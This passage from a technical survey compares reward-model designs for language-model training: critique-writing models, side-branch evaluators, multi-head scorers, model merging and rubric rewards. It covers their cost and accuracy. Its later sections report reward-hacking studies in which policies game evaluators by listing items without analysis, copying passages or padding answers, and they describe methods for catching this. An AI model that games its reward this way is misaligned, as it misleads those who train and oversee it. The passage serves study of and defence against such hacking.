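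The rule of thumb leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the earlier ones. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, so going from 600 tokens to 1,000 multiplies it by about 2.8. But in a model with Llama3-8B's dimensions, attention is less than 2% of the computation at 1,000 tokens and would equal the rest only at around 60,000. The quadratic growth therefore hardly matters for five short analyses, though it does for a module that appends whole documents.

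### Why the reported times are so much lower

Waiting time and total work can differ a lot. A model can read 600 tokens in one pass because it has them all at the start, but it writes one token per pass, so a 400-token critique takes 400 passes. Five branches on separate machines can write 80 tokens each in the time of 80 passes. The Structural Reward Model can therefore return a score sooner than a generative model despite doing more work, though the team still pays for all the machines. Waiting time may matter more in live search, but total cost matters more in training, where a policy produces huge numbers of answers.

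Using separate machines doesn't fully explain why the time is so close to the scalar model's, because the main model can't start until it has the branches' text. The two stages could overlap if the branches worked on the next batch of answers while the main model scored the current one. Even then, if reading time grows in proportion to length, reading 1,000 tokens instead of 600 would take the main model about 31 seconds per 1,000 samples.

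The reported 22.8 seconds is plausible if the texts are much shorter. Those in the caffeine example have at most about 15 words each. With 20 tokens per text, the reward model would process 700 tokens, which would take about 22 seconds at the same speed. The total work would still be 6.3 times the scalar model's.

Liu and colleagues don't report the hardware, the length of the texts or which generative model they timed. Their appendix on efficiency describes branches that produce "feature representations", which a "lightweight" final layer combines. If they timed that design, their figures don't apply to evaluator text appended to the input.

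### What critiques add to accuracy

The extra computation may be justified if the text makes the scores better. Ye and colleagues, who used single critiques rather than five side branches, found that the benefit shrinks as the amount of preference data grows. They trained reward models on between 5,000 and 200,000 pairs, with and without critiques from Command R+, a model with about 100 billion parameters. The critiques helped most with up to about 50,000 pairs. With 200,000, the models did about equally well with or without them.

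Better critiques replaced more training data. A reward model trained on 5,000 pairs with Command R+ critiques matched one trained on about 90,000 pairs without critiques, and 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo critiques outperformed 200,000 without. This is useful for a team that lacks the budget for many labels but can pay to generate a critique for every answer it scores.

Critiques can also help on one kind of question and hurt on another. When Ye and colleagues started from the already strong Command R, GPT-4 Turbo's critiques lowered accuracy on reasoning by about three points but raised it on tricky chat questions from 73.9% to 82.5%. Those questions pair a good answer with a superficially appealing one. Side branches also helped most where the wrong answer had the more attractive style, so written analysis may be especially useful for keeping reward models from being misled by style.

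A system could use less compute by asking the critic for a score instead of giving its critique to a reward model. Ye and colleagues tried this with Command R+. On reasoning questions, it scored the better answer higher only 7% of the time, or 37% if it wrote a critique first. A reward model trained with its critiques reached 81%. The gap is probably exaggerated, because the critic scored each answer from 0 to 10 and a tie counted as a failure, so many of its failures may have been ties.

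*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul et al., 2024) removes the separate critic. Its model, CLoud, writes a critique and then uses an extra scoring layer to turn its internal vectors into a reward. CLoud doesn't need to process the prompt and answer again to score them, so with a 400-token critique it would process 1,000 tokens in the example above.

They trained CLoud in three steps:

1. The model learned to imitate critiques written by Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model.
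2. It wrote its own critiques of the training answers, which replaced the larger model's.
3. It learned to score answers accompanied by its own critiques, while continuing to practise writing them.

CLoud beat ordinary reward models on RewardBench by 4.65 percentage points with 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 with 70 billion. When the reward models selected the best of 16 answers, the gains in win rate were smaller, at 1.84 and 0.89 points. Llama 405B judged that test and had also written the original critiques, which may have favoured CLoud.

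When Ankner and colleagues skipped the second training step, the scoring layer was trained on the larger model's critiques but had to score using CLoud's own. Accuracy dropped significantly, and the best-of-16 win rate fell by 3.31 and 1.56 points, more than CLoud's advantage over an ordinary reward model. A team that retrains one side branch of a Structural Reward Model runs the same risk, since the scores could get worse even if the analyses get better.

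Ankner and colleagues also had CLoud generate several critiques of each answer and averaged the resulting scores. This added at most 0.70 points on reasoning questions, a small gain given that each extra critique requires another round of text generation.

Later work has looked for better sources of critiques. Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, have the reward model write its own, filter them for quality, and then train it on critiques and rewards together, which removes the need for a stronger model. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses critiques from people and includes a test that could help a team decide which text is worth paying for. GPT-5.5 turns human feedback on a pair of answers into a checklist of three to seven points, and the test matches these with the claims in a model's critique. The score is

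F1 = 2M / (a + h)

where M is the total amount of matching, a is the number of claims in the critique and h is the number of points on the checklist. A critique with five claims, four of which fully match a five-point checklist, scores 0.8. If it made ten more claims that matched nothing, it would score 0.4. Applied to side branches, the same test would expose text that adds length without covering what people noticed.

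### Search results, order and truncation

Retrieved evidence is another kind of added text. Peng and colleagues tested RewardAgent's factuality module with evidence the language model wrote from memory and with evidence from Google. Overall scores were slightly lower with Google, but scores on individual tests changed much more.

| Test | GPT-4o mini, memory | GPT-4o mini, search | Llama3-8B, memory | Llama3-8B, search |
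|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, normal | 86.0 | 84.2 | 79.3 | 76.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 60.2 | 59.7 | 53.5 | 49.9 |
| JudgeBench | 68.2 | 60.7 | 52.9 | 55.2 |
| IFBench, simple | 78.7 | 68.1 | 70.2 | 74.5 |
| IFBench, normal | 69.2 | 80.5 | 63.9 | 69.2 |
| IFBench, hard | 78.0 | 76.1 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Overall | 72.5 | 70.3 | 63.2 | 62.5 |

Search lowered both versions' scores on RM-Bench. On JudgeBench, it lowered the GPT-4o mini version's score by 7.5 points, or about 12 of the 154 pairs, but raised the Llama version's slightly. Peng and colleagues reasonably suspect that irrelevant search results distracted the module, but they didn't test this. Evidence about facts should hardly matter on IFBench, which tests constraints, yet two of the scores there moved by more than 10 points in opposite directions. Some of the JudgeBench drop could be the same kind of noise.

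An analysis's position in the input may also matter. Liu and colleagues append their five analyses in a fixed order and don't report trying another, so nobody knows whether the fact-checking branch's influence comes partly from its position.

Adding evaluator text can also push an input past the reward model's length limit. The reward model in *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes at most 4,096 tokens and cuts longer inputs in the middle, keeping the first 512 tokens and the last 3,584. A conversation of 4,000 tokens would fit, but adding 400 tokens of analysis would remove 304 tokens of the conversation. The reward model could then receive a fact-check of a sentence that had been cut.

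### Adding scores instead of text

A team can save computation by giving up some or all of the text. The table extends the earlier example to the main alternatives.

| Design | Tokens processed | Work relative to scalar | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five side branches, texts appended | 4,400 | 7.3 | Five analyses |
| Five fine-tuned modules, scores added | About 3,000 | 5.0 | Five numbers |
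| One model that writes a critique, then scores | 1,000 | 1.7 | One critique |
| Five scoring layers on one network | 600 | 1.0 | Five numbers |
| Five models merged into one | 600 | 1.0 | One number |

Score fusion saves only part of the computation, because each module still has to read the whole prompt and answer. It avoids only generating the evaluator text and running the final reward model on a long input.

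The saving is much larger if the modules are prompts to one unchanged language model, as in Go and colleagues' system of 13 questions. If every prompt starts with the conversation, the server can process the conversation once, store the result and reuse it for each question. With 40-token questions, the total would be about 1,120 tokens, less than twice the scalar model's work. Models fine-tuned separately for each dimension can't share the stored result.

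### Five scores from one reading

Multi-Head ProbeRM reads the prompt and answer once and gives the answer separate scores for accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to the context. A language model generated these dimensions from 70 pairs of answers, but the method would also work with a list chosen by people.

Wang, Wu and colleagues first trained Qwen3 as an ordinary scalar reward model on about 95,000 preference pairs, then froze it. Two stronger language models rated the answers in 10,000 pairs from 1 to 5 on each dimension, and the average of the two ratings became the target. For each dimension, the researchers then trained a small scoring layer, called a head, to predict that target from the frozen model's internal vectors:

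s = 1 + 4 / (1 + exp(−(w · z + b)))

Here z is a list of numbers taken from six layers of the network, w is the head's list of weights and b is a constant. Every score is between 1 and 5. If w · z + b is 0, the score is 3, and if it is 1, the score is about 3.9. The reward is the plain average of the five scores.

In the 8-billion-parameter version, the five heads have about 250,000 weights in total, so they add almost no computation to reading the input. The researchers timed models of similar size on the same two graphics processors. Their second timing set has 1,000 teacher-judged pairs from educational products.

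| Model | JudgeBench, 620 pairs (seconds) | Teachers' pairs, 1,000 (seconds) | Average accuracy, four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 110 | 767 | 60.0% |
| Skywork scalar model (2024) | 158 | 779 | 64.7% |
| Multi-Head ProbeRM | 149 | 788 | 68.1% |
| Qwen3 with a written rubric (AutoRubric) | 3,061 | 1,528 | 55.8% |
| RM-R1, a reasoning judge | 8,020 | 1,466 | Not reported |

The extra time needed to generate text evidently varies a great deal. RM-R1 took about 50 times as long as the Skywork model on JudgeBench, but less than twice as long on the teachers' pairs. Liu and colleagues' ratio of about five between generative and scalar models is therefore only one value in a wide range.

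Most of the gain in accuracy came from training on the teachers' average rating rather than from having five dimensions. The scalar model that Wang, Wu and colleagues started from averaged 62.5%. A single head trained to predict the average of the teachers' ratings raised this to 67.0%, and five heads reached 68.1%. In the 4-billion-parameter version, going from one head to five added only 0.2 points. The comparison leaves out the strongest scalar models. On RM-Bench, Multi-Head ProbeRM scored 73.0%, while Nandakishore measured 92.3% for Skywork-Reward-V2-8B.

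Five heads that all use the same vectors might also fail to score the dimensions separately. To test this, Wang, Wu and colleagues had a language model damage one quality at a time in 200 good answers. People checked the edits, and the 4-billion-parameter version scored the results. On average, the score for the damaged quality always fell the most, which supports their claim that the heads differ. But damaging clarity lowered the compliance score by 0.86 and the accuracy score by 0.63, as well as lowering the clarity score by 0.93. Introducing factual errors lowered the accuracy score by only 0.15.

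An unclear answer lost four times as many accuracy points as a false one, possibly because the clarity edits were more drastic. Even so, a team that trusted a low accuracy score could easily look for a factual error that wasn't there. A written fact-check would at least have to specify the supposed error. The heads also can't look anything up, so they can't replace a module that checks today's prices.

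### Merging separately trained models

Merging combines the weights of several trained models into one network. In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried merging three reward models for Chinese legal answers, using dimensions they developed with legal experts. The style model scores the writing, the element model scores how well the answer covers the relevant parties, facts, statutes and decision, and the chain model scores the reasoning that connects them.

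All three models began as the same Qwen3-8B. If θ₀ stands for its original weights and θ_d for the weights after training on dimension d, the merged model's weights are

θ_merged = θ₀ + Σ (θ_d − θ₀)

For example, if a weight started at 0.50 and the three training runs moved it to 0.52, 0.49 and 0.50, its merged value would be 0.51. Running the merged model takes a third of the computation needed to run all three models separately.

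The table gives the results of three tests. The style test measures how often a model picks a genuine legal text over a generated one. In the other two, the reward model picks one of five candidate answers, and the table shows the quality of its picks. The baseline is random choice for the style test and the candidates' average quality for the others.

| Dimension | Baseline | Separate model | Merged model | General Skywork V2 model |
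|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 50.00 | 81.75 | 69.75 | 78.50 |
| Element | 49.63 | 66.32 | 65.77 | 68.04 |
| Chain | 45.41 | 50.46 | 46.84 | 50.19 |

Merging kept 97% of the element model's improvement over the baseline, but only 62% of the style model's and 28% of the chain model's. These losses occurred even though the three sets of weight changes were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity of at most 0.03, which suggested that they wouldn't interfere. Cai and colleagues added the changes at full strength and left other weightings to future work.

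Merging is currently hard to recommend. The merged model outputs a single number, so a team can no longer separate style from reasoning in the score. A general-purpose scalar model of the same size also did better on all three tests.

For style, an evaluator that takes even less compute beat the merged model. It is a formula, also written by Cai and colleagues, that compares an answer with real court judgments on five measures, such as legal vocabulary and sentence length. Sentences in the judgments average 64.7 characters, with a standard deviation of 45.3. An answer with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 30 would be 29.1 away from those values. Dividing by 26.1, the average distance for real documents, gives a deviation of about 1.1. The formula averages the five deviations and reverses the sign, so closer matches score higher. It was right 79% of the time, needs no neural network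 to run, and shows which measure is off. It works because court judgments have a settled style, so it would be much less useful for customer service.

### Writing the text only when someone will read it

A team could also produce far fewer analyses by scoring every answer with five heads and running the side branches only on answers that an engineer will inspect. In the running example, scoring a million answers takes 600 million tokens, and writing five analyses for each of 500 bad cases adds 1.7 million, or less than 0.3%.

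The drawback is that these analyses would not affect the score. They might correctly identify what is wrong with an answer, but an engineer trying to repair the reward model would still need the heads' five numbers to find what caused the low score.

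## How separate evaluators hold up when a model is trained against them

A score that is easy to compute is useful only if it stays accurate while a policy learns to raise it. Training pushes the policy towards answers that the evaluators' designers never saw, and an evaluator that scores ordinary answers correctly can score these incorrectly.

Go and colleagues expect a short list of chosen features to hold up well because it leaves out accidental patterns. The opposing argument is that a policy can satisfy any fixed module with little effort. For example, if a coverage module gives points for naming the relevant entities, the policy can list them all without explaining any. In Liu and colleagues' industrial results, hallucination fell after training with side branches. This doesn't settle the question, because the results compare finished policies and don't show whether reward and quality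 diverged during training.

### Selecting among 256 answers

Go and colleagues tested their compositional models with best-of-N selection instead of training. A language model with 780 million parameters wrote up to 256 answers to each of 100 prompts. Choosing from more answers is a harder test of the reward model, because the answers are more likely to include one that it scores too highly.

In the first test, Go and colleagues fitted two reward models of the same kind to separate sets of 10,000 comparisons. Model A picked one answer from a set, and both models scored it. A's errors influence which answer it picks, so A tends to score that answer too high. The difference between A's score and B's shows how much A's score depends on its particular training data. For ordinary reward models, the two scores diverged as the number of answers grew. For compositional models built on Flan-T5-XL,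 they stayed much closer, even with 256 answers. The scores also stayed close for the GPT-3.5 version, but the researchers could afford to test it on only 16 answers.

Agreement between the two compositional models, A and B, is weaker evidence against gaming than it seems, because both use the same language model's answers to the same 13 questions and differ only in their 14 coefficients. If that language model rates answers as more factual just because they are detailed, A and B will both overrate an answer that exploits this error.

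The second test uses a method from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), in which a fixed "gold" reward model takes the place of people. The gold model labels the training pairs, and a second reward model, the proxy, learns from those labels. Researchers then select answers by their proxy score and check the gold score. Go and colleagues used existing reward models trained on larger datasets as gold. As the number of answers to choose from grew, the gap between proxy and gold scores widened for every kind of proxy, but it was smaller for the compositional models and opened later. This suggests that choosing the features delays overoptimisation but doesn't prevent it.

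These tests cover hand-chosen features and open-ended answers, but they only select among answers that the starting model already wrote. Training can make an answer common even if the starting model would write it only once in a million attempts. Gao and colleagues also found that the gold score follows a different curve under reinforcement learning than under best-of-N, so nobody can infer the result of training from a test with 256 answers.

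### Three rewards that restrain one another

An older experiment did train a policy against separate evaluators. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had people mark three kinds of error in answers to questions about supplied passages, then trained one evaluator for each kind. The relevance evaluator judges each part of a sentence, the factuality evaluator judges each sentence, and the completeness evaluator scores the whole answer. The reward is a weighted sum of the three, with weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

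Human judges rated the resulting policy better than one trained on an ordinary preference reward in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. Wu and colleagues then removed one evaluator at a time and retrained. The first two score columns give the share of segments the evaluator passed.

| Rewards used in training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
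| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the passages, which nearly tripled its completeness score. The relevance module penalizes such copying. Without the factuality reward, the policy answered directly, ignored the passages and made things up. These results are a good argument for using several modules, provided that some penalize what others reward.

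It also makes the results depend heavily on the weights. When Wu and colleagues lowered the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2, the average length rose from 75 to 110, the factuality score rose from 0.760 to 0.860, and the relevance score fell from 0.637 to 0.425. Some of the gain in factuality may not reflect more accurate answers. More than 80% of the factual errors that people marked were in direct answers rather than background material, so a policy can raise its share of true sentences by adding copied background while leaving the answer wrong.

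The scores in the table come from the same evaluators that trained the policies, so they can't show where a policy exploited an evaluator's errors. The human evaluation covered only the standard weights. The policy was a T5 model, which is far weaker than current models and may have been less able to exploit such errors.

### Evaluators whose scores overlap

The rewards in Wu and colleagues' experiment mostly competed, but modules' scores can also rise together, as most of Go and colleagues' features do. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied how this affects overoptimisation. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations using two rewards. METEOR measures how closely a reply's words and phrasing match a reference reply, and an intent score measures whether the reply does the same job, such as asking a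 question. In place of human ratings, they used an average of several other automatic measures of wording and variety.

Training on either reward alone first raised this average and then lowered it. Moskovitz and colleagues call the turning point a proxy point. When they fitted a surface to the average as a function of both rewards, it peaked at a different pair of reward values from the two separate proxy points. A team therefore can't find safe limits for a style score and a coverage score separately and assume that both still hold once the scores are combined in one reward.

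Their remedy is to let the weights change during training. In the version that did best, the policy maximises

−(drift from the starting model) + Σ μᵢ(rᵢ − θᵢ)

where rᵢ is the policy's score on reward i, θᵢ is the target for that score and μᵢ is its weight. After each step, μᵢ moves in proportion to θᵢ − rᵢ. Suppose the target for a coverage score is 0.70. While the policy scores 0.60, the weight on coverage rises. If the policy reaches 0.80, the weight falls and can turn negative, and training then pushes coverage back down. Fixed weights, like the 1.0 that RewardAgent gives every module, keep paying for a higher score after the score has stopped tracking quality.

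This method beat ordinary training with fixed weights, even though Moskovitz and colleagues picked the best fixed weights from ten trial runs. It was also steadier when they trained for three times as long. Targets 10% too high or too low gave worse results, and targets that allowed for the correlation did better than targets found separately.

But finding the targets takes repeated checks against a trusted measure of quality. For real answers, that means paying people to check them throughout training. The study also used only two rewards, one small model and no human ratings, so it only suggests how overlapping modules might affect open-ended answers.

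### How policies game rubrics

The best recent evidence comes from rubrics. These usually differ from prompt to prompt, whereas the modules are fixed, but the policy earns points the same way under both.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. One version got its reward from GPT-4o mini, a weak judge, and another from GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with stronger models on about 92% of criteria. Three frontier models from different companies then marked the same answers on the same criteria. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated

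exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN

Here w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if the training judge has newly credited the criterion since the last check, and J is 1 if all three frontier models reject it. If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 20, and all three models reject criteria with a total weight of 13, the rate is 65%.

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the policy's apparent improvement was credit it hadn't earned. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine. With the stronger judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't climb. On HealthBench, a separate benchmark, the medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

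In about a third of the cases where the judge wrongly credited a criterion, the criterion required several things and the answer included only some of them. In another fifth, the answer was on the right topic but never made the required claim. An answer that lists entities without discussing them would earn credit this way.

Training with a stronger judge solved only part of the problem. Judges that used the rubric favoured the trained policy, while judges without a rubric still favoured the untrained model. The policy improved mostly on criteria that check whether something is present, and got worse on factual correctness, relevance and conciseness. So a module can score its own dimension accurately and still help train a worse policy if nothing in the reward covers the qualities that get worse.

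Mahmoud and colleagues blame rubrics that leave out important faults. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) puts more of the blame on adding up rubric points. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics. The model's coverage score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the model wrote about 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case.

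The developers could detect the incentive before training the model, by editing its answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how many points each edit gained or lost. The middle column shows the results when a group of criteria counts only if the answer meets all of them. The last column shows the results for the developers' method, ProRubric, which also cancels a group's points for a named failure such as delaying urgent care.

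| Edit to the answer | Criteria added separately | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer changed these rewards by about a point, so when scores were combined by addition, deleting the key advice did not measurably lower the reward. Naming an item raised it substantially. Any team with hand-designed modules could run this test in a day, and it probably takes the least effort of any safeguard in this literature.

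Grouping works because it makes the value of meeting each criterion depend on the others. When the scores for three equally weighted criteria are summed, meeting one earns a third of the group's points regardless of the other two. If an answer must meet all three to earn any points, and it meets each of the other two independently 10% of the time, meeting the first adds only 1% of the points on average.

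After training, scoring the same criteria in groups recovered a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. Having the judge score the whole checklist at once recovered nearly 40%, which may help explain why Gunjal and colleagues' single-rating version did best overall. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost nothing, so length alone wasn't the cause. ProRubric reached 36.8 on the physicians' criteria and 35.0 on coverage, better than addition on both but far below the untrained model's 54.1. These remedies also lose some of the detail that made separate scores attractive, since a failed group doesn't show which criterion failed.

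The damage depended on the subject. Two judge models working without a rubric favoured the untrained model in 66% and 94% of medical pairs. They almost always favoured the trained one in creative and other writing, and leaned towards it in dialogue. In science they disagreed completely. Language models scored all of these answers, including those scored on the physicians' criteria, so no clinician judged even the medical ones.

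A model can also learn to exploit criteria written by experts. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on HealthBench's physician-written criteria. The training reward rose while a stricter panel of three judges gave the model lower and lower scores. Some of the reward was for meeting requirements that the answers had omitted entirely.

None of these studies compares the rubrics with a fixed list of modules. The list could be easier to game, because a trick that satisfies one module works on every prompt, or harder, because a team can test five modules far more thoroughly than thousands of criteria.

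### Grammar, translation and image safety

Three other studies from 2026 test combined rewards on narrower tasks. They give useful hints about hand-designed modules but no direct evidence about judging whole answers.

In *SAGA*, Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write grammatical Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian. Their reward combined a grammar check by a parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, with a score for varied vocabulary. They evaluated the results with a second parser that was not used in the reward.

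When Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues removed the vocabulary score from the Danish reward, the model still satisfied the training parser 98.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for the full reward. But the gap between the two parsers' measures rose from 0.10 to 0.22, and the model became much worse at predicting ordinary text. They conclude that the model had learned to fool the parser. That is plausible, though the gap is only just above their warning level of 0.20. The worse prediction is weak evidence for this, because removing a filter on the training pairs worsened prediction equally without widening the gap.

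Replacing graded parser scores with yes-or-no verdicts did more harm. The gap was 0.29, and the trained model did no better than the untrained one. Yes-or-no criteria made a poorer training signal here than graded ones, though they may leak less information.

The Icelandic results show that the training method matters as much as the reward. GRPO and sDPO, a variant of DPO, score new text from the policy at every step, while SAGA builds its preference pairs once per round.

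| Icelandic model | Passes the training parser | Passes the independent parser |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 70.4% | 75.8% |
| GRPO | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| sDPO | 82.7% | 71.8% |
| SAGA, one round | 88.7% | 80.3% |
| SAGA, two rounds | 85.4% | 72.0% |

The one-point drop under GRPO is too small to mean much with 400 test prompts. But sDPO raised the training parser's acceptance rate by 12 points while the independent parser's fell by 4, and even SAGA lost all its gain in a second round. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues also gave SAGA an advantage by using the independent parser to choose some of its Icelandic settings. Still, native speakers preferred the SAGA-trained model's output to the untrained model's in 80% of judgements that weren't ties.

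Adding another reward can make a model perform worse. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, trained a model to translate between Tibetan and Chinese. One reward measured similarity of meaning to a reference translation, and another was a simple rule that checked for mixed languages. With these two rewards, the model's translations scored 0.716 for similarity. Adding BLEU, which measures word overlap, as a third reward lowered the score to 0.618.

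The comparison favours the simpler pair because the measure of success is also one of its two rewards. Oddly, BLEU and the language check scored 0.638 without the meaning reward, so adding the reward that matches the measure made the result slightly worse. Perhaps the scores were badly scaled against each other. The benefit of the language check, a rule that a programmer can write in minutes, is clearer. Without it, the combination of BLEU and the meaning reward fell to 0.231 because the model mixed Tibetan and Chinese, which the learned meaning reward did not prevent.

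In *Pragma-VL*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared ways of building a reward model for questions about images, where answers should be both helpful and safe. With a single score, the model correctly ranked 79.1% of pairs of clearly different answers. Accuracy was 85.5% when they trained separate helpfulness and safety scores, froze them, and then trained a small network to combine them. It was 96.3% when they trained the two scores and their combination together.

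They argue that errors in frozen evaluators carry through to the final score, a problem that would also affect the frozen side branches of the Structural Reward Model. But the frozen scores were fairly accurate, at 92.6% for helpfulness and 87.9% for safety. Much of the loss may have come from the combining step, because the correct balance between helpfulness and safety depended on the question and the small network, as they describe it, received only the two scores. Accuracy on fixed pairs also doesn't show which design would be harder for a policy to exploit.

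### Catching the problem during training

A team can't tell from the training reward whether a policy is gaming it. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, that reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint, long after the panel's scores had stopped improving.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a check in which a stronger judge from a different model family grades the same answers as the training judge every 20 training steps. The warning sign is a widening gap between the two judges' scores, because a judge that is always too generous by the same amount would produce a constant gap.

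Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy absorbs what the rubric asks for. It tracked the panel's scores in all four runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's. But the signal can only show whether the policy has learned to follow the rubric. If the rubric leaves out conciseness, the signal can keep improving while the answers get longer and worse.
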